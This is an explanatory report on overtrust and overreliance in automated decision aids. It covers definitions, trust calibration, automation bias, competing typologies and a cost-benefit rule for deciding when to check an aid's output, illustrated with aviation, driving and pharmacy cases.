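# Overtrust in automated decision aids: what it is, what causes it, and why outputs go unchecked

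## What overtrust is, and how it differs from overreliance

Overtrust in automation is trusting an automated system more than its capability warrants. These systems are mostly decision aids, which give a person a warning, classification, recommendation or answer and leave the decision to that person. A fire warning in a cockpit is a decision aid, and so is an AI assistant that a programmer asks for code. Researchers first studied overtrust mainly in aviation, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

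*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports an early experiment that put flight crews through a simulated engine shutdown to compare two kinds of electronic checklist with the traditional paper one. Mosier later described the scenario from the captain's point of view in *Myths of Expert Decision Making and Automated Decision Aids*. A twin-engine airliner takes off from San Francisco after a report of birds near the end of the runway. During the climb, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly and goes out. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears with an electronic checklist for a fire in the left engine, whose steps include shutting that engine down. But the engine readings on the centre panel show that the left engine faltered for a few moments and recovered, while the right engine is deteriorating fast and is probably more badly damaged. The electronic aids show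 nothing about the right engine. A captain who follows the checklist shuts down the better engine and has to fly back to the airport on the worse one.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report the result: 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when the automated checklist advised it, against 25% of those with a traditional checklist. Two cautions apply. They describe the engine as the one that was not on fire, which is tidier than Mosier's version, where the left engine did set off a fire warning and the mistake lay in giving up the healthier of two damaged engines. They also give percentages without the number of pilots behind them, so the gap is better read as a large effect than as a precise one. (And a quarter of the pilots with the traditional checklist got it wrong too. The scenario is hard, and only the difference between the groups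 can be put down to the automation.)

The pilots may have trusted the checklist too much, but shutting down the left engine doesn't prove that they did. The simulator would have recorded the same shutdown if a pilot had never glanced at the readings, or had glanced at them and run out of time to think. Mosier and colleagues drew a conclusion about behaviour, which was that crews gather less information when the procedure is more automatic. They found this both for checklists that encourage crews to read the aircraft's state off the checklist instead of the instruments, and for crews who performed the steps from memory, with no machine to trust.

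### Trust, reliance and calibration

Attempts to separate these explanations usually start with Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. The definition includes both conditions because people need trust only when both are present. A captain who could see for certain which engine was failing, or who lost nothing by guessing wrong, would not need to trust the checklist.

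The most important word in the definition is "attitude". Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish these using a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour where circumstances allow. In this framework trust is an attitude, while reliance, meaning what the user does with the aid, is a behaviour. They argue that anyone who defines trust as a behaviour will confuse its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and the user's grasp of the situation, which also change what people do.

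Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, unlike trust and reliance, and Lee and See equate it with the machine's capability. They plot trust against capability and call trust calibrated when it lies on the diagonal, where the two match. Overtrust lies above the diagonal, where trust exceeds capability, and distrust lies below it.

Treating a decision aid's capability as its reliability makes this more exact. Let *r* be the probability that the aid's output is right in a given situation, and let *e* be the user's estimate of that probability. The user overtrusts the aid when *e* > *r*, distrusts it when *e* < *r*, and is calibrated when the two are equal. This simplifies a little, because an estimate is a belief, and Lee and See treat trust as the attitude that the belief supports. The simplification is useful because an estimate, unlike a feeling of confidence, can be compared with the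 aid's true reliability.

The phrase "in a given situation" matters because an aid can be more reliable in some situations than in others. In an invented example, a fire-warning system's advice is right 99% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when birds have hit both engines. A pilot who assumes it is 95% reliable everywhere trusts it slightly too little on average. After a bird strike to both engines, the same estimate means the pilot overtrusts the system by 45 percentage points.

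Lee and See describe two kinds of specificity in trust. Functional specificity is high when trust follows the capabilities of the aid's separate functions and modes, and temporal specificity is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. They also define resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. A user with poor resolution trusts an excellent aid and a mediocre one about equally. A user's trust can therefore match the aid's average capability and still be too high in the cases where the aid fails.

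### Overtrust without overreliance, and the reverse

Overreliance is following an aid, or handing it a task, when one should not. Overtrust is one cause of overreliance, and two hypothetical cases show why they are not the same.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist believes that the dosing software never makes a mistake, when it actually gets about one prescription in two hundred wrong. The hospital requires the pharmacist to work out every dose by hand before releasing it, and this catches the errors. The pharmacist overtrusts the software but does not overrely on it. If the hospital dropped the rule, wrong doses would start to go out, even though the pharmacist trusted the software no more than before.

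Overreliance can occur even when trust is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a claims analyst correctly believes that an aid gets one recommendation in three wrong. The documents that would reveal the errors are a click away but take five minutes to read, and the analyst's quota allows twenty seconds per claim, so the analyst approves everything. Teaching the analyst about the aid's error rate would not help, because the analyst already knows it.

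Something like the second case happened, with much more at stake, during the 2003 Iraq War, when the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and three aircrew died. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigations later found that the operators had followed the system's automated threat classification even though they had noticed that it was unreliable and that some of its displays were wrong.

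Operators can also trust an automated system without using it. Lee and See point out that operators may intend to use a system they trust but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. An observer who inferred trust from use would wrongly conclude that these operators distrusted the system.

A bad outcome doesn't prove overtrust. If an aid is right 94% of the time and the user has no other evidence, a perfectly calibrated user may sensibly follow it every time and will be wrong 6% of the time. Blaming the user for any of those errors requires showing that the user could have known better.

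### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

That requirement is part of the concept of automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an aid's cue, or the absence of one, even when other available evidence contradicts it. An influential definition, which Jovchevski and colleagues take from a 1998 study by Mosier and others, describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". On this account, the user relies on the cue as a mental shortcut instead of looking for the relevant information.

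The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the user acts on a wrong output, as when the pilots shut down the left engine. In an omission error, the user fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. An omission error was also possible in the engine-fire scenario, since the aids showed nothing about the right engine and a crew could have assumed it was fine.

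An error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the flight instruments. Without those discrepancies, the same act would not be automation bias. They also exclude errors made under an unreasonable workload, and apply this to Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to produce lists of potential targets. Evidence suggests that analysts often approved its targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes in a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that the analysts cannot have had time to verify a target, the resulting killings are due to wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, which shifts the blame from the analysts to whoever set their pace.

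Complacency is monitoring an aid less than the situation requires. It overlaps with automation bias, and a complacent operator is likely to make omission errors, but automation bias concerns people's decisions rather than their monitoring. An operator who stops looking at the instruments during an uneventful flight is complacent even if no error results. Researchers therefore usually have to infer complacency by comparing how many failures people miss when they do the same job with and without an aid.

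In a NASA-supported comparison of this kind, described in *Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka had 80 undergraduates each fly eight short trials on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups faced the same events, so a dull task or poor eyesight cannot alone explain the misses.

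On six further occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were right whenever they disagreed with the aid, but they still followed the aid 3.92 times out of six on average, which was a commission error each time. All six recommendations were followed by 23.1% of the students, and only one student followed none.

By the definitions above, the students overrelied on the aid even though, judging by their own estimates, they distrusted it. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but the students put these figures at about 81% and 82%, some 12 or 13 percentage points too low.

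One objection to this reading of the result concerns specificity. When the aid contradicts an instrument that is never wrong, the aid's reliability in that situation is zero, so any confidence in it at that moment is overtrust. Skitka asked for estimates covering the whole session, which cannot show whether a student saw the contradiction and sided with the aid or never looked at the gauge. The study does establish that a low general opinion of an aid does not prevent people from following it when it is wrong. Researchers still disagree about whether overtrust causes automation bias or whether saving effort is enough to produce it.

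A general readiness to trust machines is not a good predictor either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to identify people prone to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people who scored high caught 53.4% of its failures and the others 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

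### The opposite error

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) supplied the terms that most later work uses for relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is not using automation when it would do better than the manual method. Lee and See connect these terms to their graph, saying that overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust may lead to disuse. These links don't always hold, since Skitka's students distrusted the automation but still misused it.

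Disuse is common too. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) start from the finding that operators often under-use some aids and rely too heavily on others. Lee and See give an example of disuse from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. A related tendency is called algorithm aversion in more recent research. Jovchevski and colleagues summarise it this way: people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes then discount, avoid or override its advice, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. They trace this research to a 2015 study by Dietvorst and others.

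Overtrust and too little trust are opposite errors, and a remedy that only makes people more suspicious may replace the first with the second. In Skitka's study, students who had the aid responded correctly to an average of 83.0 of the 88 events where it worked, against 71.9 for students who did not have it. Even with the errors that the aid induced, students who had it averaged more correct responses over the full 100 events, 88.7 to 83.7. Taking the aid away would have prevented the commission errors but made the students worse at the job overall.

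## Three ways to classify overtrust: outcome, perspective and process

Researchers broadly agree on what overtrust is, but they have no common way of classifying cases of it. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues noted that a shared framework was missing in *Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda that came out of a 2020 workshop. Existing typologies come from road safety, medical ethics and philosophy, and they are hard to compare because they classify different things. Some classify cases by outcome, or what followed from the trust. Others use perspective, or whose knowledge makes the trust count as excessive. The rest use process, or how the person came to trust the aid and what they did about evidence against it.

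An invented case shows how much the three classifications can differ. A pharmacist on a hospital admissions ward uses a regulator-approved system that identifies loose tablets from photographs. It identifies 99% of tablets correctly overall, but only 80% of small, round, white ones. The pharmacist has used it on about a hundred tablets, hardly any of them white, and has never known it to be wrong. One evening a patient brings in a bag of small, round, white tablets. The system names a blood-pressure drug, and the pharmacist, 99% sure that this is right, writes it in the patient's notes. The tablets are actually blood thinners. Each is stamped with a code that the pharmacist could have looked up in half a minute. By chance, a doctor recognises the tablets the next morning, before the mistake has done any harm.

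In terms of outcome, the pharmacist accepted a wrong answer, but the doctor happened to notice it before it caused harm. In terms of perspective, the manufacturer's engineers, who have the test results, could have known that evening that the pharmacist was too confident, but the pharmacist did not know. In terms of process, the pharmacist's confidence came from the approval and from a good record with other tablets, and the pharmacist never looked for the evidence that would have corrected it. If the doctor had not noticed, only the outcome would have been different.

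### Outcomes and luck

Distinguishing commission errors from omission errors sorts cases by outcome, and so does counting accidents. In *Toward overtrust-free advanced driver assistance systems*, Itoh describes an experiment that shows the problem with counting accidents. Twelve people drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. This version could brake at no more than 0.25 G (a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity) and did not respond to stationary objects. Itoh told the drivers that the braking had a limit, but did not tell them the limit or mention stationary objects.

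In 84 trials, the car in front braked at 0.35 G, harder than the system could match, and three ended in a crash. In another 12, the car in front changed lanes after a long drive, leaving the driver heading for a stopped queue of traffic, and one ended in a crash. There were no crashes in 24 shorter trials that also finished with a lane change and a stopped queue.

Counting only the four crashes could miss cases of overtrust. A driver who trusted the system just as much but reacted faster would have avoided a crash, and the count would group that driver with people who never trusted the system at all. Itoh therefore also analysed how late the drivers braked.

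In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) illustrate the same problem with a mother who argues that unboiled tap water is safe for preparing baby food because she has raised four children and they all survived. Their survival doesn't settle whether she is right or just lucky. Ullrich and colleagues define overtrust by behaviour, as seeming to trust a system, or at least using it, beyond its actual capabilities. This definition covers the lucky cases and, as they acknowledge, people who use a system out of habit without any thought of trusting it.

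The size of a possible loss can also matter, even when no loss occurs. Aroyo and colleagues quote a definition by Wagner and others in which a person overtrusts a robot by misunderstanding the risk, because they underestimate the chance of a mistake, the loss it would cause, or both. By this definition, a pharmacist who knew that the system was 80% reliable for white tablets could still overtrust it by assuming that a mix-up between blood-pressure drugs and blood thinners hardly matters. Lee and See compare trust with capability, so by their standard this pharmacist would not be overtrusting the system.

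### Inagaki and Itoh's six axes

The most detailed typology comes from research on cars. In *Human’s Overtrust in and Overreliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Inagaki and Itoh (2013) observe that people use "overtrust" and "overreliance" as if they were synonyms. For them, overtrust concerns the driver's diagnosis of whether the system deserves trust, and overreliance concerns the driver's choice of action.

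Overtrust and overreliance each have three axes. Overtrust varies with the dimension of trust (which aspect of the system the driver misjudges), the target object (what the driver is trusting) and the chances of observation (how often the driver sees it work). Overreliance varies with the type of action selected, the benefits the driver expects from relying on the system, and the time available for the driver to intervene.

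Two years earlier, Inagaki (2011) had worked through four of the six in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, which compares adaptive cruise control with a pre-crash safety system. The pre-crash system tightens the seat belt and warns the driver when a collision is near, then brakes by itself if the driver is late. Drivers see cruise control work every day, so they easily form a picture of what it can do, and may extend that picture to a traffic situation that looks familiar but differs slightly. Few drivers ever see a pre-crash system act. Relying on cruise control also frees drivers to do things such as stretch their legs or work out the route, and they can usually take over if it does something unexpected. A pre-crash system acts for only a few seconds, which is too short for drivers to make use of the time saved and probably too short for them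 to intervene.

This comparison was relevant to a dispute over Japanese policy on pre-crash systems. At the time, these systems softened collisions rather than preventing them, because regulators worried that drivers would stop watching the road if the car handled every emergency. Inagaki used the axes to argue that this worry did not fit pre-crash systems, because drivers would have to risk their lives on a system they had never seen working to gain a few free seconds.

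The argument's weak point is its focus on the few seconds when the system acts. A driver who believes that the car will brake in an emergency can read messages for the whole journey, which is a considerable benefit. Itoh notes that drivers may knowingly take more risks when they think a system has made driving safer, which psychologists call risk compensation. So the benefits axis should cover the whole period over which a driver relies on a system, and on that reading the regulators had a point.

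The other two axes, target object and type of action, matter most for an aid with several parts or several uses. In the pharmacy, one person might trust the image recognition too much, and another might trust the drug database behind it too much. They could rely on the system by accepting a name it gives, or by assuming a tablet is harmless because no warning appeared.

Inagaki defines overreliance more narrowly than this report has so far, as a wrong decision to rely on a system that results from overtrust in it. The claims analyst who knows that a third of the aid's recommendations are wrong, but approves them anyway for lack of time, would not be overrelying by this definition.

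### Four things a driver can misjudge

The classification by dimension of trust goes back to a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray, which distinguished trust in a system's foundation, performance, process and purpose. A driver can overrate any of these.

Foundation is the assumption that the system respects the laws of nature and the order of society. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, imagine a foreign car on Japanese roads, where traffic keeps left. Its automation may misread a sign that exists only in Japan, and a driver who doesn't know that the rules differ will trust it too much. In a subtler example from Inagaki (2018), *信頼・不信・過信* ("Trust, Distrust, Overtrust"), a self-driving car follows the vehicle ahead into a junction and is still there when the light turns red. The driver had assumed that the car would first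 check that it could get across, as the traffic rules require.

Performance is the expectation that the system will keep working well. In Inagaki's account, the typical mistake is to conclude from a system's perfect record that it will handle whatever comes next. Liu and Hiraoka give the example of automatic emergency brakes. Rain and snow reflect the radar waves that some of these systems use to detect obstacles, and glare and shadow interfere with the cameras that others use. A driver who has used the brakes only in good weather may not know about these problems.

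Process concerns how the system works. Inagaki describes a driver testing a lane-keeping system with one hand resting lightly on the wheel. The car holds its lane on the straight, but at a gentle left-hand bend, well within the system's ability, it goes straight on towards the line. The system has switched itself off because it has detected no steering from the driver for some time. The driver is right that the system can handle the bend but misunderstands the logic that determines when it operates.

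Purpose is the most confusing of the four, because researchers define it differently. Inagaki uses it to refer to motives. A driver who cannot understand why the car is doing something, but assumes that it must have a good reason, overrates its purpose. Liu and Hiraoka use it to refer to what the system is for. Their example is a driver who expects adaptive cruise control, a system for reducing the driver's workload, to make an emergency stop. The first driver needs an explanation while the car is acting, whereas the second needs to be told before setting off that adaptive cruise control is not an emergency braking system.

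Even under the second meaning, researchers draw the line between performance and purpose differently. Itoh says a driver who expects cruise control to brake harder than it can is mistaken about its performance, while one who expects it to brake for a stopped vehicle is mistaken about its purpose. Liu and Hiraoka classify expecting cruise control to deal with any emergency stop as a mistake about purpose.

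Itoh also puts the matter formally. As before, *r* is the system's true reliability and *e* the user's estimate of it, but each now depends on the situation *s*. Let *D* be the set of situations for which the designers built the system, and *U* the set in which the user expects it to work. The user overtrusts the system if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. *e*(*s*) > *r*(*s*) for some situation *s* in *D*, so the user overestimates the system on its own ground.
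2. *U* contains situations outside *D*, so the user expects the system to work where its designers never meant it to.
3. The function that the user expects differs from the function that the system has.

Comparing overall averages would miss this. Suppose that half of all braking situations are gentle and 30% are moderate, and that cruise control handles both perfectly. The remaining 20% call for hard braking, up to 0.25 G, and here the system succeeds nine times in ten. Its overall reliability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. Now take a driver who has seen it brake at up to 0.2 G without a single failure, trusts it completely up to that point and expects nothing beyond it. The driver's overall trust is 1.0, which exceeds 0.98, yet Itoh says that this is not overtrust. (That holds only if the failures all happen above 0.2 G, which the example leaves open.)

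The conditions are useful mainly because they call for different remedies. Under condition 1, Itoh says, the main remedy is to make the system more reliable. Under conditions 2 and 3, the system may be working as designed, and the user's understanding of it needs correcting. All four simulator crashes were of this kind. Three drivers relied on the system beyond its braking limit, and one expected it to slow down for stopped traffic. Video showed all four awake, undistracted and looking ahead, so a simple lapse of attention is unlikely to explain the crashes.

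### Excessive by whose knowledge?

The driver who ran into the queue believed something false, but it isn't obvious how that driver should have known better. Itoh had told the drivers nothing about stationary objects, and the practice drives included none. Meeting a stopped queue in an earlier trial would not have helped much if the driver braked before finding out what the system would do. The trust was excessive given what the experimenter knew. The most one can say from the driver's perspective is that a careful person might have wondered how the system handled stationary objects.

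Definitions of overtrust often ignore this difference. Inagaki defines it as concluding that a system is trustworthy "when it actually is not", so a driver can overtrust a system even if they could not have known it was untrustworthy. Aroyo and colleagues write that overtrust exceeds the level of trust that is "rationally or objectively ideal", but the same level of trust can be ideal by one of these standards and excessive by the other.

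To separate them, let *q* be the reliability that the evidence available to the user supports. An estimate *e* can be too high for the facts (*e* > *r*) or too high for the evidence (*e* > *q*). The pharmacist's estimate of 99% was too high only for the facts. The true reliability for white tablets was 80%, but the regulator's approval and a clean record supported an estimate of about 99%. If a colleague puts a brand-new system's reliability at 99% because the salesperson was charming, that estimate is too high for the evidence, even if the system turns out to be right 99.5% of the time.

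Liu and Hiraoka are unusual in asking who can judge whether a driver overtrusts a system. They say overtrust occurs when the driver trusts the system and the system cannot handle the driving task. Drivers may know whether they trust the system, but while driving they can seldom tell whether it can handle the task. The car's computer has no direct access to the driver's trust. Liu and Hiraoka conclude that a third party with both pieces of information should make the judgement. This could be a monitoring system or the same driver looking back later. They acknowledge that drivers usually recognise their own overtrust only in hindsight.

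A monitoring system can detect signs of overtrust before an accident happens. For example, an early form of cruise control cannot bring a car to a halt. If a camera shows that the driver's foot has not moved towards the brake while the vehicle ahead is slowing down, the driver may be trusting the system too much. The driver might instead be distracted, or planning to brake at the last moment.

### Good and bad routes to trust

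*Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, by the ethicists Starke and Ienca, sorts trust and distrust into eight cases according to whether the person trusts the system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person's reason is a good one. One case is trusting a trustworthy system without a good reason. Most of the examples concern patients.

| | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a trustworthy system | It has a sound record and proper validation, or a regulator's approval | It is convenient to use |
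| Trusts an untrustworthy system | One recommendation agreed with medical guidelines | The developers marketed it aggressively |
| Distrusts a trustworthy system | It once gave dangerous, outlying advice | The patient believes an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the company's chief executive |
| Distrusts an untrustworthy system | Its developers trained it only on data from other populations | A reason unrelated to the system's faults |

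Starke and Ienca accept only two of the eight cases, trusting a trustworthy system for a good reason and distrusting an untrustworthy one for a good reason. They consider the other six misplaced. The most surprising is trusting a trustworthy system for a bad reason, because it need not lead to a bad outcome. A patient who trusts a good system because it is convenient gets the same sensible prescription as a patient who looked into its record.

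They reply that the fault lies in how the person came to trust the system. They compare this with the traditional account of knowledge, which requires justification as well as true belief, so a lucky guess doesn't count. By analogy, trust isn't well placed just because the system happens to be good. They also argue, more practically, that someone who trusts one system without scrutiny will probably do the same with the next, which may be dangerous.

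The practical argument is the stronger of the two, but it is a prediction about habits, and some people may be careless about one convenient tool and careful about everything else. There is also a tension with their working definition of trust, which is a disposition to give a system discretion over a medical task "based on a cognitive assessment" of it. A patient who has only noticed that the system is easy to use has hardly assessed it, though "convenient, so good enough" may count as a weak assessment.

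A patient can have a good reason to trust an untrustworthy system, such as seeing one of its recommendations agree with the guidelines. Starke and Ienca say that a patient who checks every recommendation this way doesn't trust the system in their sense, because the patient has given up no discretion. The danger is that one agreement persuades the patient to stop checking. Starke and Ienca mention Watson for Oncology, an AI system that recommended cancer treatments, some of which were too aggressive.

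### Evidence not consulted and evidence overridden

Starke and Ienca classify how trust begins, while Jovchevski and colleagues classify what a person does once the aid has given an answer and evidence against it is available. In weak automation bias, the user follows the aid without consulting the evidence. In strong automation bias, the user knows about the evidence and follows the aid anyway. The pharmacist who never looks up the code shows the weak form. One who looks it up, sees that it belongs to a blood thinner and still writes down the blood-pressure drug shows the strong form, although the patient's notes would be the same in both cases.

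They regard weak automation bias, which resembles complacency, as negligence. They describe strong automation bias as deference, because the user gives the aid's output more authority than the evidence against it. They find this deference troubling even apart from the errors it causes, because a professional who defers this way no longer exercises the judgement the job demands.

Some evidence suggests that the two also have different causes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an early study by Skitka and others in which all the information was easy to get. In that study, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted following a computer's advice despite contrary information. In later work, Skitka's team found only a weak relationship between such beliefs and commission errors, and argued that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to get. This fits the idea that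 overtrust matters most when the evidence is easy to see, though comparing two separate studies is a weak test.

Strong automation bias is less closely linked to overtrust than Jovchevski and colleagues suggest. They say that it reveals an excessive transfer of trust to the system. But Aroyo and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and others in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which involved damaging property or leaking information. The erratic behaviour lowered participants' opinion of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but did not affect their willingness to comply, and they carried out most of the requests. They may have been polite, or assumed that the experimenter wanted them to comply. In either case, they disregarded what they had seen without trusting the robot any more. The Patriot operators, who had noticed that some of their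 displays were wrong, may have been in a similar position.

The division also lacks a middle category for people who look at the evidence without taking it in. A computer log could show that the pharmacist opened the right page of the reference, but not whether they read it.

### The pharmacist under each scheme

All of these schemes can classify the pharmacist's mistake. The last column gives a change to the story that would alter the verdict.

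| Scheme | Verdict on the pharmacist | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission and omission | Commission error, without harm | The system only gives warnings, and gave none: omission error |
| Lee and See's calibration | Overtrust, 99% against a true 80% | Averaging over all tablets: calibrated |
| Inagaki and Itoh, overtrust | Overrates performance; the target is the tablet recognition; many uses, few chances to see an error | The ward learns the right answer for every tablet: more chances to see errors |
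| Inagaki and Itoh, overreliance | Accepts the answer unchecked; saves half a minute; has ample time to intervene | An emergency that leaves no time for a lookup |
| Itoh's conditions | Condition 1, an overestimate within the system's intended use | The manual excludes small white tablets: condition 2 |
| Starke and Ienca | Trusts a trustworthy system for a good reason, so no fault | The pharmacist trusts it because it is easy to use: misplaced trust |
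| Jovchevski and colleagues | Weak automation bias | The pharmacist looked up the code: strong. The code had worn off: no automation bias |

The sharpest disagreement is over the pharmacist, who is a clear case of overtrust by calibration but not at fault under Starke and Ienca's taxonomy. Starke and Ienca assess the system as a whole, and a system that is right 99% of the time and has a regulator's approval passes. Calibration can be assessed separately for each kind of tablet. Someone could get the opposite answer from Starke and Ienca's taxonomy by arguing that no system with an 80% success rate on white tablets deserves trust in a hospital. Starke and Ienca give no threshold that would settle the matter.

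Jovchevski and colleagues would still fault the pharmacist. The two verdicts are compatible here, because it can be reasonable to trust a system in general but careless not to read a readily available code.

Itoh's classification of this case depends on the manual. If the manual excludes small white tablets, the pharmacist has used the system outside its intended range, whether or not anybody on the ward has read the warning. This is a good reason to classify overtrust separately from assigning blame.

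The chances-of-observation axis fits this case less well than it fits cruise control, because a driver sees whether cruise control slows the car in time. The pharmacist sees a name on a screen, which looks the same whether it is right or wrong, and so may have learned very little about the system's errors after a hundred uses.

### Is overtrust only visible in hindsight?

Only one of these verdicts, "without harm", depends on the doctor happening to recognise the tablets. But nobody would have examined the pharmacist's conduct if the mistake had gone unnoticed. One could therefore object that "overtrust" is just what people call trust after it has ended badly.

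Outcomes affect people's trust in automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which people made an initial identification, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then gave a final answer. A wrong recommendation reduced their trust more when the final answer was also wrong, even though that answer depended partly on them. A correct recommendation did not raise trust any more when the final answer was right than when it was wrong. These participants were adjusting their own trust, and an investigator judging somebody else's might be more careful. But investigators usually know the outcome too, and it is often much worse than a wrong answer in an experiment.

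Yet overreliance can sometimes be identified without hindsight. Liu and Hiraoka discuss a fatal 2016 crash in the United States, in which a car's partial automation failed to detect a white truck crossing the road in strong sunlight. The car required constant supervision, but the driver had held the steering wheel for only 25 seconds of the preceding 37 minutes. A passenger could have recognized this as overreliance half an hour into that period. The driver's beliefs are harder to establish. Liu and Hiraoka infer that the driver overtrusted the system, but someone who knew the risk and took it anyway would have driven the same way.

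Defining overtrust by probabilities answers most of the objection. If the pharmacist is 99% sure that the system is right about any white tablet, but it is right about only 80% of them, the pharmacist overtrusts it every time, even when its answer is correct. A user who is 80% sure does not overtrust it, even when it fails. A yes-or-no definition such as Inagaki's is more vulnerable to the objection, because a single failure can look like proof that the system was never trustworthy.

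But the way we describe the situation can reintroduce hindsight. The system's reliability is 99% for tablets in general and 80% for small white ones. It is zero for small white blood thinners that the system has just identified as a blood-pressure drug. Under that last description, any confidence in the system was overtrust, and describing other failures the same way would make every one of them a case of overtrust.

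Describing the situation using only features the user could have observed before acting prevents this. Those features include the tablet's colour but not its true identity. The same rule makes it fair to put the aid's reliability at zero when it contradicted the gauges in Skitka's experiment, since the students could see the gauges and knew they were always right. The rule doesn't settle whether the pharmacist should have known how unreliable the system was for white tablets, which is again a matter of perspective.

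The stamped code is a harder case because the pharmacist could see it but needed half a minute to find out what it meant. If the code's meaning counts as part of the situation, the system's reliability was zero. Otherwise it was 80%. To choose between these figures, we have to decide whether the pharmacist should have looked up the code, which depends on how long the lookup takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

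## When an output should be checked, and how a shortfall is measured

We can calculate whether the pharmacist should have looked up the code by comparing the time and effort a check would have taken with the harm it was likely to prevent.

Take an invented aid that reads figures off scanned invoices for an accounts clerk, who can compare each result with the paperwork before entering it. Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, *d* the chance that checking reveals the error if there is one, *L* the loss that the clerk avoids by finding it, and *c* the cost of checking. A check only helps if the output is wrong and the check reveals it, which happens with probability *p* × *d*. It therefore saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, and the clerk should check when

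*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose 2% of outputs are wrong and a check catches only 70% of errors because some scans are faint. An error that gets into the accounts takes 500 minutes to trace and undo, and a check takes 5 minutes. Checking an output saves 0.02 × 0.7 × 500 = 7 minutes on average, so it is worth the 5 minutes.

A clerk who believes that only 1% of outputs are wrong estimates that a check would save 3.5 minutes, and mistakenly skips it because of overtrust. But if the scans were worse and *d* fell to 0.4, a check would save only 4 minutes, and skipping it would be correct even for a clerk who knew the true error rate. In that case, an uncaught error would not be evidence of overtrust.

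Equivalently, the clerk should check when *p* is above a threshold of *c*/(*d* × *L*), which is about 1.43% in the original example. Overtrust changes what the clerk does only when the true error rate is above the threshold and the clerk's estimate is below it. If the aid were wrong 10% of the time and the clerk thought 5%, the estimate would be further off, but the clerk would still check every invoice.

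Because of this threshold, making an aid more accurate can increase the number of errors that go undetected. Suppose the developers improve the aid so that only 1.4% of its outputs are wrong. A check now saves an average of 4.9 minutes, less than the check takes, so the clerk rightly stops checking. Undetected errors then rise from 0.6% of invoices to 1.4%. The average time spent on checks and errors still falls from 8 minutes per invoice to 7, but an auditor who counted only errors would find more than twice as many after the upgrade.

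The pharmacist could have looked up the code in half a minute, and a legible code would almost certainly have revealed the mistake. At the pharmacist's own estimate of a 1% error rate, finding one mistake would take about 50 minutes of checking. Mistaking a blood thinner for a blood-pressure drug is plainly worse than losing 50 minutes' work, so the pharmacist should have checked. The true error rate was 20%, so the pharmacist did overtrust the aid, but this doesn't justify the missing check, since knowing the true rate would only have strengthened the case for it.

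The simple rule ignores the harm that checking can do. The clerk may misread a scan and "correct" a figure that was right, and when an aid is usually right, there are many more good outputs to spoil than bad ones to fix. If this happens to 1% of the right outputs, and each false correction also wastes 500 minutes, checking loses an average of 0.98 × 0.01 × 500 = 4.9 minutes. That leaves a saving of 2.1 minutes, which no longer justifies a 5-minute check.

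### Whose loss, and which decision?

The clerk's employer may have more to lose than the clerk. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. Their formula for the net benefit of checking, which they call the verification surplus, is a fuller version of the rule:

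(1 − *p*ₐ) × ((*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*_w − *C*_w) × *φ*(*s*) − *C*ᵥ(*s*)

Here *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI succeeds, so 1 − *p*ₐ is the *p* of the simple rule. The worker chooses how much effort *s* to put into checking, which determines both the chance of finding an error, *φ*(*s*), and the cost of looking for it, *C*ᵥ(*s*). The middle term, *p*_w(*b* + *ℓ*) − *C*_w, corresponds to *L*, where *b* is the worker's benefit from success, *ℓ* is the worker's loss from failure, *p*_w is the chance that the worker gets the task right when redoing it, and *C*_w is the cost of redoing it. Finding an error is therefore worth less to a worker who would need a long time to redo the task and might still get it wrong.

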